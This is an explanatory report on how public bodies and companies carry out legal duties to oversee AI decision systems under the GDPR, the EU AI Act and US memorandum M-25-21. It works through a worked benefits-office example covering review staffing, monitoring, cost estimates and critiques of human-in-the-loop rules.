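# How institutions turn formal duties to oversee AI into working monitoring and review

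## What oversight duties require and what it takes to carry them out

Human oversight of AI means that people supervise an AI system and can correct its output or stop it. Public bodies, hospitals, banks and employers use such systems to help them make decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan or whose claim needs further review. EU law and US government policy now impose oversight duties on many of these institutions, requiring them to supervise the systems they use. An oversight duty is easy to accept, but carrying it out takes staff, time and the power to change decisions, and many institutions don't provide enough of these.

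A benefits office that pays sickness benefit might buy software that reads every application, compares it with other records and flags some claims for investigation. A case handler then opens each flagged claim, asks for more documents if needed, and decides whether to pay. Under EU law, the company that developed the software is the provider and the office is the deployer. The legal definition of a deployer, quoted by the German technology association VDE, is any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. An office that builds its own software and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer, according to the definition of provider reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

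The case handler is the reviewer, the person who checks the system's output in a particular case, before or after it takes effect. A handler who finds nothing wrong with a flagged claim and pays it has made an override, a decision to depart from the output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine produces with too little checking, makes overrides less likely. The office is also profiling the claimant, because the software uses personal data to predict something about them.

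A flag can harm a claimant even when a person makes the decision, because the claimant waits for the money in the meantime. *Recital 58* of the EU AI Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) notes that people who apply for benefits typically depend on them and are vulnerable in relation to the authority that pays.

### The duties and their dates

The oldest of the main duties comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. An institution that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention,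 give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 also applies to automated processing that doesn't use AI, such as a simple list of rules.

Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on the word "solely". It does not cover an office whose handlers really decide, but it arguably covers one whose handlers confirm every flag, because European data protection authorities have treated token human involvement as no involvement since 2018. The EU's Court of Justice also held in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling that a credit score can itself be the automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

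The AI Act's duties depend on how AI is used, and they still apply when a person handles the end of the process. Annex III of the Act lists the stand-alone uses that count as high-risk, the label that triggers the strict duties. Point 5(a), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page, a set of worked examples, treats flagging a claim for a fraud check as evaluating eligibility, in a case that almost exactly matches the office above. The flag determines which applications face further scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal, so it materially influences access to the benefit even though a human case handler takes over. Annex III exempts the detection of financial fraud from its credit-scoring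 category but has no matching exemption for benefits.

The law firm Freshfields likewise reads the Commission's draft guidelines on classification to mean that human involvement cannot take a system out of the high-risk class. The Commission released the guidelines on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*).

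Three articles of the Act matter most for oversight. Article 14, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any particular case, and stop the system safely. The provider must make these actions possible, but the article doesn't oblige anyone to override the system and leaves that decision to the deployer.

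Article 26 then requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs and tell people that it plays a part in decisions about them. Neither article fixes a caseload or a minimum time per case, and Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so much depends on how "necessary" is interpreted.

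Article 27 requires an impact assessment, a written account, usually prepared before use, of the harm a system might do and how the institution will limit it. The requirement applies to public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how often and for how long it will use it, the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the human oversight measures, and what happens if a risk materialises, including arrangements for complaints. The deployer then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act.

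For US federal agencies the equivalent is memorandum M-25-21 from the White House budget office. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, directed agencies to apply seven minimum practices to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with legal or otherwise significant effects on rights, safety or access to important services. The agency must:

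- test the system before deployment;
- complete an impact assessment;
- monitor performance and adverse effects;
- train the people who operate it;
- ensure suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- collect feedback from users and the public.

Vought presumes that AI used to detect fraud against government services is high-impact. An official who concludes that the AI is part of a decision process but not a "principal basis" for the result can rebut this presumption by documenting that conclusion in writing. The benefits office's flag would meet the EU's test of material influence more easily than this "principal basis" test. Agencies may also exempt small pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice that would unacceptably impede critical operations. The memorandum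 does not cover software that only follows human-written rules, and it creates no rights for the public.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 4 (AI literacy of staff) | 2 February 2025; weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| M-25-21, minimum practices | 3 April 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 27, for stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
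| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, for public authorities' high-risk systems already on the market | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which had been due on 2 August 2026, by sixteen months. Legislators explained that technical standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) cautions that this is not a general pause, since most transparency rules kept their dates.

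In the regulation, the 2030 deadline covers high-risk systems meant for public authorities that are already on the market when the duties begin. The law firm Cooley's timetable lists it as a new deadline for all high-risk systems meant for public authorities, but the original Act had the same date for systems already on the market. A benefits office that starts using a newly developed product in 2028 must therefore comply at once, while one that buys another copy of a model first sold in 2026, with the design unchanged, has until 2030. This gives offices and suppliers some reason to keep old designs, even though those designs were not made with Article 14 in mind.

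The EU has loosened the AI Act's general requirement on staff skill. Article 4 used to oblige providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, but that duty doesn't apply until December 2027.

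### From the duty to a working review

To do all this, an institution needs oversight capacity, which consists of staff, skill, time, information, tools and authority. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the term for AI research laboratories as the ability to understand a process and the resources to control it. The paper distinguishes this capacity from the oversight an organisation achieves, because an organisation can leave capacity unused to save money or out of negligence. The distinction also applies to a benefits office with little change.

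The office first needs a list of its AI systems that records each one's owner, supplier and version, and the decision its output feeds into. US agencies must compile such an inventory every year, and most must publish it. The inventory is also one of the ways they report on the minimum practices that fell due in April 2026. In the EU, a public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. An office without a list tends to discover its systems by accident. For example, a team leader might switch on a fraud-scoring module that arrived in an update to the case-management software, and the legal department might first hear of it from a claimant's lawyer.

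Classifying a system means deciding, in writing and with reasons, whether the strict duties apply. The European Commission's examples show how fine the distinctions are. Software that only tells the office which handler should take a claim falls outside the benefits category. A chatbot that answers a handler's legal questions about a particular claim is high-risk, while one that looks up the claimant's age is exempt. A tool that summarises medical reports is also exempt, because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. That exemption therefore depends on how handlers work. If they are under pressure and read only the summaries, the reason for the exemption no longer holds, even though the software hasn't changed. The flagging software cannot be exempted in any case, because a system on the Annex III list that profiles people is always high-risk.

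*Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) based on interviews with AI developers, sellers and users, warns that the Act's broad definitions could open loopholes in how AI systems are classified. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes a more ordinary failure, which is that most teams have opinions about classification but few have an approved written decision.

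Before the software goes live, the office must assess it. A useful assessment would run it on several thousand of the office's own past claims with known outcomes and compare the errors across groups of claimants. Agencies that lack the source code must still test the software, and Vought tells them to query it and observe its outputs, or to send the vendor test data and obtain the results. He also requires a reviewer from inside the agency who took no part in development, and a signature from the person who accepts the risk. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act is looser on testing. It asks for descriptions of risks and measures, and in similar cases lets a deployer rely on an assessment the provider has already made. Since July 2026 it has also let deployers include relevant parts of their data protection assessment. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal analysis,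 argues that Article 27 is only a minimum and that member states may demand more of their public bodies. The sign that an office skipped the assessment is usually a document written too late, such as one written in June for a contract signed in March, with an accuracy figure taken from the supplier's brochure.

Reviewers need time, information and authority. Suppose the software flags 600 claims a month and the office has four reviewers with 120 hours each for this work. That gives them 48 minutes per claim, enough to read a file and perhaps make one phone call. If the supplier adjusts the threshold and the flags double, they have 24 minutes. Reviewers also need to see why the software flagged a claim and to have access to evidence the software did not use, because otherwise they have nothing to check the flag against. And they need the authority to pay a flagged claim without asking permission.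 If agreeing with the software takes one click and disagreeing takes a memo to the manager, the office is showing reviewers that it prefers them to agree. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, has drawn up a checklist of such conditions, and the Spanish AI regulator, AESIA, has published a manual for Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*. In practice, according to IAPP, teams asked for proof of oversight produce an organisation chart.

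The office cannot tell whether the software works by reviewing single cases, however well it reviews them. It also needs monitoring, which is continuing measurement of the system and its results while it is in use. Suppose the reviewers find a real error in 150 of the 600 flagged claims, or one in four. If the office also checks 200 unflagged claims picked at random and finds errors in 40 of them, or one in five, the software is doing little better than picking claims at random, and it is putting hundreds of honest claimants through an investigation every month. The office would not know this without the random sample. It also has to repeat the measurements because of drift, the change in a system's performance when the people, the data or the setting have changed since the test. A new benefit rule or a wave of redundancies at one local employer can be enough to cause drift.

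Monitoring depends on records, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An office that keeps them only that long may have none left when a claimant's appeal comes up in the eighth month. An office may also find that the supplier holds the logs and that the contract gives it no access to them.

Complaints give an office information about faults with little effort, but the office can easily waste it. Claimants must know that software played a part, so Article 26 requires deployers to tell them. The complaints staff must be able to see the flag and the reasons for it. Somebody must also count complaints by system as well as by claimant. Otherwise, forty people could appeal and thirty win, and the office would correct the thirty files one at a time while the team that runs the software never heard about them.

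None of this helps if the office cannot correct or stop the system. EU deployers with reason to think that a system presents a risk even when used as instructed must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority without undue delay. US agencies must safely discontinue a high-impact use that does not meet the minimum practices. To do either, the benefits office needs a named person with authority to switch off the software, a contract that allows it, and a way to choose claims for investigation by hand. The last is the hardest. If the office, when it bought the software, cut the staff who did that work, it will keep using a system it knows is faulty because the alternative is to check nothing. Even after the office stops the system, claims that it wrongly refused stay refused until someone reopens them.

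### Two ways of falling short

An office can fail at any of these steps in two ways. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a 2012 review by the organisation scholars Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell of research on why organisations' formal policies and daily work diverge, distinguishes them. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule but does not carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, it carries out the rule faithfully, but the activity does little or nothing to achieve the rule's purpose.

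In the benefits office, policy-practice decoupling occurs when the procedure requires handlers to read the whole file but they confirm flags in ninety seconds. An inspector can find this in an afternoon by checking the time stamps. Means-ends decoupling is harder to detect. Handlers take the 48 minutes, read everything, write down their reasons and keep the logs, but wrong refusals are as common as before, perhaps because the file contains only the data that caused the software's errors. Since every document is in order, only a comparison of outcomes would expose the problem. Both kinds of decoupling lead to paper compliance, meaning documents and procedures that formally satisfy the duty but leave decisions unchanged.

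The distinction matters for the remedy because inspections and fines can plausibly make an office follow its own procedure, but if the procedure does not work, they only make the office do more of it. Bromley and Powell thought that growing demands for accountability were making means-ends decoupling more common, as organisations put real effort into activities that others can audit. If that holds for AI, some of the duties above could be contributing to the problem.

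People who work on AI oversight disagree about which failure is most common and how to fix it. Some think human review can work, but that institutions have so far designed it badly and understaffed it. Others would bar an institution from using a system until it has shown evidence that its oversight catches errors. A third group expects little from institutions without outside pressure, and looks to courts, regulators, auditors and journalists to make them carry out their duties. A fourth would impose fewer duties and put the effort into automated monitoring, which checks every decision instead of the few a person has time to read.

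## The case for better designed and better staffed human review

Supporters of human review accept that it often fails, but blame how institutions set it up. In their view, a reviewer who confirms every flag is usually short of time, information or authority, all of which the employer could supply. They also think researchers have already worked out what a reviewer needs, so institutions have little reason to delay providing it.

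### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, proposed four conditions on which much of the later work builds. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can do that reliably only if some available action would avert the harm (causal power) and the person knows about that action (epistemic access), can carry it out (self-control) and wants to (fitting intentions). The paper counts a reviewer as effective if and only if all four conditions hold.

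Causal power means that the reviewer can change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives no such power, and neither does a right to object if the institution ignores objections by default. Advisers in Poland's job centres had this power formally but often couldn't use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, the centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories with different levels of support, and advisers could override the result. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Advisers also had excessive workloads and no clear guidance on when to override.

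Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would help. In the Basque Country, police officers and judges receive scores from a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. Many reportedly lacked the training to interpret the scores and were unsure how to use them in decisions. A benefits handler would have the same problem if the screen showed a risk score of 0.83 with no explanation.

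Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, which takes sustained attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. EDPS replaces self-control with "agency" when it restates the four conditions, and agency includes the freedom to override the system without fear of the employer. Breaks and shorter shifts will help a tired reviewer, but they won't remove the fear of being punished for an override.

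A reviewer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk and give due weight to other interests. An employer can undermine these intentions even when no reviewer is malicious. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and often issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

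On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An office therefore can't fairly blame a handler for a wrong refusal that the handler had no power to prevent or no way of knowing about.

The definition is deliberately vague about how much power or knowledge is sufficient, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts. But this means an office can't use the definition to find out whether it has done enough. It can tell whether handlers know enough mainly by seeing whether they catch errors, which is what it wanted to learn. Sterz and colleagues also list sixteen factors that help or hinder reviewers, from time pressure to domain expertise. They credit only training with helping all four conditions, though they base these judgements on theory and earlier studies and ran no trial of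 their own.

Training can fail when other parts of the job discourage careful review. In March 2026 the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published findings from its work with over 30 employers on automated recruitment, as the law firm A&O Shearman reported in *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager can open every candidate's answers and was trained to review all the scores, but in practice reviews the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager enters them.

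Most of the employers thought they had meaningful human involvement, so an institution's own account of its checking is weak evidence. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations that use AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking.

Regulators can most easily write rules about a reviewer's authority and knowledge. The law firm Burges Salmon writes in *Automated decision making* that the UK's draft guidance requires the decision-maker to review the case while the outcome can still change, be able to change it, understand the system and take the relevant data into account. An employer could meet most of these requirements on paper and still leave a manager too little time to review each application properly, for example by assigning 300 to clear by Friday.

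### Capability, feasibility and the screen

A reviewer may be ready to act but have no workable action to take. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates oversight capability from intervention feasibility. Capability includes the reviewer's authority, skill, willingness and grasp of the situation, and how well they coordinate with colleagues. Feasibility depends on the circumstances, such as whether a suitable action is available at that moment, what it would require and what harm it might cause.

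A senior handler at a benefits office may have the authority to switch off faulty software and know how to do it. But if the office has cut the staff who chose claims by hand, she has no workable alternative to the software, and more training would not give her one. The office would have to pay for a manual fallback, including in quiet months.

The framework also divides oversight into layers. Real-time reviewers handle single cases, technical staff watch aggregate results, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. In one example, a system scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager warned about transcription errors can ignore one applicant's score, but only a technician with figures for whole groups can see that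 the scores of non-native speakers have shifted and stop the scoring.

Dividing the work can leave no one responsible for part of it. Members of the team found that this could happen with two official overseers when they filled in their template for the hiring case. Trying the template on four cases, including air traffic control and insulin delivery, exposed gaps in plans but did not test whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

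Reviewers may also misunderstand their job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked twelve people with experience of marking student work to check an AI system's grading of 82 answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most participants still started re-marking every answer and comparing their marks with the system's, which they later judged inefficient. Some felt useless or bored, and some discussed concentrating on the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which is a poor way to find errors.

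The participants then designed better interfaces on paper. They sorted answers so that reviewers could find special cases, such as students just below the pass mark, and they asked to see where the system was least certain. Two of the four groups left out the accept-or-reject choice for each answer, and one group separated finding errors from fixing them. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with a psychological model of good work to produce twelve considerations for designers, on matters such as variety, feedback, clear roles and a manageable load.

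A marker who checks a well-chosen part of the answers may be doing the job properly, but the same approach would be wrong in a benefits office, where a handler who skips a flagged claim leaves the claimant without a human decision. The ICO says human involvement must extend to every candidate, including those with low scores.

Changing the order in which the screen presents information is more promising. People who see a score first tend to notice the evidence that fits it, so Sterz and colleagues suggest letting reviewers form their own view before they see the output. Handlers will usually know that the software flagged a claim, since that is why they have it. But the office could still hide the score and reasons until handlers have recorded a first view, or mix in claims that the software did not flag.

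A better interface doesn't always produce better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer. A new interface helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Added confidence without added accuracy could be harmful in a benefits office, because a case handler who is confident but wrong sees less reason to ask a colleague.

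### The checklist as a working specification

EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* is the closest thing to a specification that institutions can follow. EDPS wrote it to help EU institutions assess their own arrangements, and cautions that it is not a formal compliance test. The law firm DLA Piper recommends it to companies in *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026).

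The checklist includes a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during review, and compulsory breaks after demanding decisions. These measures guard against the haste and fatigue that lead reviewers to confirm the system's output without properly checking it. EDPS does not specify the maximum workload. The limit will protect reviewers only if the office bases it on how long a careful review takes, rather than dividing the incoming claims by the available staff.

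Reviewers should also have authority to halt the whole system when they suspect a general fault. Without it, a handler who sees the same mistake in ten files can correct those files but can't stop the system from repeating it. EDPS adds that reviewers must be able to halt the system without risk of reprisal, a protection that the Polish advisers lacked even for single overrides. DLA Piper recommends that the contract and internal rules specify who may pause the system and how quickly.

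For decisions with legal effects or a high impact, such as a withdrawal of funds, EDPS wants more than one independent reviewer, to catch individual mistakes and biases. A second reviewer who sees the first decision can examine the reasons for it, but may simply agree. Two reviewers who don't know each other's views avoid that influence, but they will disagree more openly and need a written rule for deciding the outcome.

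People become less vigilant when they rarely find anything wrong. Planted errors address this. Airport security uses threat image projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners at once whether they caught them. A benefits office could add invented claims to the review queue, each wrongly flagged and containing clear evidence that the flag is wrong. Since the EDPS allows such tests only where they harm nobody, the office would have to keep the invented claims out of its payment and debt systems.

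Reviewers should periodically decide some cases without the system. Gaube and colleagues warn that using AI can erode the expertise that overseers need, and a handler who can no longer judge a claim alone cannot properly judge whether the system was right to flag it. Deciding cases unaided also gives staff practice in the manual procedure that the office would need if the system were shut down.

Auditors should read a fixed share of the decision logs, 10% in EDPS's example, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. This can reveal rubber-stamping and errors that look isolated in a single file but recur across many. In its 2025 report, EDPS cautioned that sampling usually happens after the harm and does nothing for people outside the sample, so it can't replace review of individual cases where the stakes are high.

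Finally, managers should receive regular figures on oversight, such as the share of errors that reviewers detect and how often they override the system. Managers who see only the number of closed cases will tend to reward speed, as they did in Robodebt. But override rates are hard to interpret on their own. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. DLA Piper points out that a process with almost no overrides may have an excellent system or reviewers who rely on it too much. Planting errors in the cases helps to distinguish the two. Reviewers who rarely override the system are probably reading the files if they catch nine planted errors in ten, but probably not if they catch only two.

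### What it would cost one unit

EDPS doesn't estimate the resources these measures would require, but a rough estimate is possible for the benefits office. Its four reviewers already spend all their 480 hours a month on 600 flagged claims. Suppose they propose to refuse or cut the 150 claims in which they find errors, and the office adopts the measures below. The quantities are illustrative assumptions.

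| Measure | Assumption | Extra hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Workload quota | Seven first reviews a day per reviewer instead of 7.5, over 20 days | 32 |
| Second independent reviewer | 150 proposed refusals or cuts and 50 approvals, 48 minutes each | 160 |
| Settling disagreements | 20 claims, one hour each | 20 |
| Planted errors | 20 invented claims, 48 minutes each to review and an hour each to write and score | 36 |
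| Decisions without the software | 20 extra claims, 48 minutes each | 16 |
| Sampled logs | 60 reviewed claims, 20 minutes each | 20 |
| Training on known failures | Four hours for each of the four reviewers | 16 |
| Figures for management | Five hours a week for four weeks | 20 |
| **Total** | | **320** |

The office would need two and two-thirds more posts, and staff time per flagged claim would rise from 48 minutes to 80. Second reviews take up half of the extra time. The second reviewer's claims include the 50 approvals so that the reviewer can't be sure what the first one decided. Without second reviews and the disagreements they produce, the remaining extra work would take 140 hours, or a little over one post. The authority to halt the system costs almost nothing until someone uses it, but the staff who could then select claims by hand would be in addition to these posts.

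The table also leaves out the other half of the log sample, the claims that the software passed. Reading all 200 unflagged claims from the earlier example in full would take 160 hours. This would bring the added time to 480 hours and double the size of the unit.

An office that can't hire could instead raise the software's threshold so that it flags no more than about 360 claims a month, which is what the existing four reviewers can handle at 80 minutes per claim. Setting a quota without adding staff or reducing flags would create a queue of people waiting for sickness benefit.

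### Would the measures work together?

The main objection is that nobody knows how many wrong refusals those 320 hours would prevent, because researchers have tested few of these measures together in working offices. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most oversight research as conceptual or limited to controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and notes that studies of real settings are only beginning. Even Gaube and colleagues, who favour careful design, say the conditions for effective oversight are not yet understood. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that institutions already know what to do.

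The sources are also less independent than they seem. Markus Langer, a psychologist at the University of Freiburg, co-wrote the Sterz, Gaube and Faas papers, and EDPS took its four conditions from the Sterz paper, so the agreement among these sources is better evidence that they share a theory than that findings have been repeated.

Some of the measures could also interfere with each other. A first reviewer who expects a second may read less carefully. If managers turn override frequency into a target, handlers can meet it by overriding correct flags. Sterz and colleagues themselves think accountability can make reviewers more attentive but can also deter overrides, for instance when each one requires a report.

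Supporters can reply that some parts of the package have evidence behind them. EDPS cites research in which people who met system failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards. An office could also test the package itself by planting errors for some months before changing anything, then introducing the quota and the second reviewer in one team and comparing how many planted errors each team catches. With 20 planted errors a month, one office would learn slowly, so several would need to pool their results. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a range of approaches from simple checklists to full empirical evaluations, and the pooled test would still be cheaper than a full evaluation.

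The checklist works well for errors that somebody thought to plant, but less well for means-ends failures, such as those that arise when a claimant's file contains only the faulty data that misled the software. Even two rested and independent reviewers will probably reach the same wrong answer from that file. They would need evidence from outside it, which the checklist doesn't clearly provide for.

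EDPS also limits how much an institution may ask of its reviewers. According to the checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm is poorly designed and should stay out of production until its developers have dealt with the risks. EDPS doesn't define "frequent". The benefits office's handlers set aside 450 of 600 flags each month. Even if a flag is only a reason to look more closely, as the office's managers might argue, a reviewer can't undo the delay that a wrong flag has already caused. Since the office's random check showed that this software does little better than chance, the office would do better to stop using it and spend the 320 hours choosing claims by hand.

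## The case for making institutions prove that oversight works before use

The benefits office learned that its software was little better than chance only after honest claimants had been investigated. Some researchers would try to prevent this by requiring institutions to show that the software and the human review both work before using them on anyone. They doubt that a reviewer can be the main safeguard, however well the institution designs the job, and they think a rule that requires one can make a bad system look acceptable.

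### Two flaws in the rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan has made the fullest case for this view. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies and sorts them by what they require people to do.

Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. An institution can escape such a rule by adding a person who approves everything. Another fourteen stress that officials must have discretion to depart from the output. That discretion helps only if officials can tell when the output is wrong, and in the experiments Green cites, people often can't. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input, for instance from a reviewer who understands how the system works. Green finds little evidence that explanations and training give reviewers the ability these policies depend on.

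His first criticism is therefore that people can't do the job the policies give them. The job is also somewhat circular. Agencies often buy an algorithm because they think its judgments will be better than their staff's, and then rely on the same staff to notice when those judgments are bad.

Green's second criticism is that the policies let agencies use controversial tools without anyone having fixed them. With a reviewer in place, an agency can answer complaints about accuracy by pointing out that a person decides, and the vendor can say that its product only gives advice. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, partly because they remained free to reject it. The court also required written warnings about the score's limits, but a later experiment found that such warnings had limited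 effects.

The two criticisms are partly connected. If better design made reviewers reliable, as supporters of human review expect, the sense of security would no longer be false. But agencies and vendors could still pass responsibility to the reviewer.

### Responsibility without control

Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) describes what he calls quasi-automation, in which people act as a rubber stamp in an otherwise automatic process. His cases are self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger records, and content moderation on social media. Rules on automated decisions don't apply to such a process because a person takes part, while rules on human decisions assume that the person had a real choice.

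EU law may have narrowed this gap. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that an institution can meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still make decisions that count as automated under the GDPR. They read the SCHUFA ruling as covering some cases in which the human decision-maker had real power to decide otherwise.

When a partly automated process fails, the human operator tends to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in a 2019 paper, calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest operator.

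*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how the USS John McCain, an American destroyer, collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let crew members transfer the steering between stations without noticing. The screen showed which station was steering, but in very small type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. The system was not AI, but a benefits office could similarly blame a handler for a wrongful refusal and keep the AI system that contributed to it.

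A reviewer may also have reason to fear blame before anything has gone wrong. Many US states require doctors who prescribe opioids to consult an algorithm that scores the patient's risk of misuse. Its maker insists that the score doesn't replace the doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. Researchers worry that the tool flags cancer patients as people who go from doctor to doctor for drugs, an error a doctor could easily correct if it were safe.

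*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise warns that failures in such arrangements often lie outside the person's control, and that the person can become a scapegoat.

### What the reviewer is there to do

Before an institution can prove that oversight works, it has to decide what the oversight is for. Crootof and her co-authors found that lawmakers rarely specify this. Lawmakers tend to assume that people and machines are good at different things, so combining them will provide the strengths of both. The combination can also have the weaknesses of both, as when a reviewer delays a decision and then approves the machine's mistake.

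The paper lists nine roles, and one person can fill several of them. The last column of the table applies the roles to the benefits office.

| Role | What the person is there to do | What would show success |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias, and allow for unusual circumstances | Fewer wrong decisions than without the person |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Staff can choose claims by hand during a shutdown |
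| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | The reasons match how the office really decided |
| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person | Claimants can put their case to someone before a refusal |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | Whoever answers for a refusal could have prevented it |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | The person is present |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Refusals go out no faster than handlers can read files |
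| Warm body | Keep a human job | The post still exists |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Claimants understand what the office needs from them |

People who oversee AI need different powers depending on their role. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who only explains decisions needs to understand how the office reached them. Someone whose role is to absorb blame needs no power. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people now assigned to oversee AI are stand-ins.

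A law requiring human review could also protect jobs even if the reviews caught no errors. The Social Science Research Council reports that US bills requiring a human in the process have continued to spread in 2026, and that unions see them as vital protection against job losses. Its example is a new Washington State law that requires physician review.

Michigan's unemployment agency shows why it matters how institutions measure the success of oversight. Its fraud system, MIDAS, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often didn't check, and treated a failure to reply as grounds to take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93% of the fraud findings made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewers probably helped, although the cases they saw may have differed from the rest. To settle a lawsuit,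 the state promised to involve a person in every fraud finding, but it could keep that promise without lowering the 44% error rate.

### What an institution would have to show

Green proposes a two-stage process that would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. In the first stage, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and some uses would be off limits however accurate the algorithm was. If the agency can justify the use, it must then show with empirical evidence that its proposed oversight works. In the second stage, the agency submits both justifications to democratic public review, and it may adopt the algorithm only if they are approved.

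The benefits office's software would probably have failed in the first stage. Public review would also have let claimants' groups ask for its error rates before the office signed the contract. Review does not guarantee a good decision. An elected body might still approve a weak system in the hope of saving money, but it would at least have to do so in public and with the evidence in front of it.

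Article 27 of the AI Act and the US memorandum M-25-21 both call for an assessment before use, but neither requires the institution to show that its reviewers catch errors.

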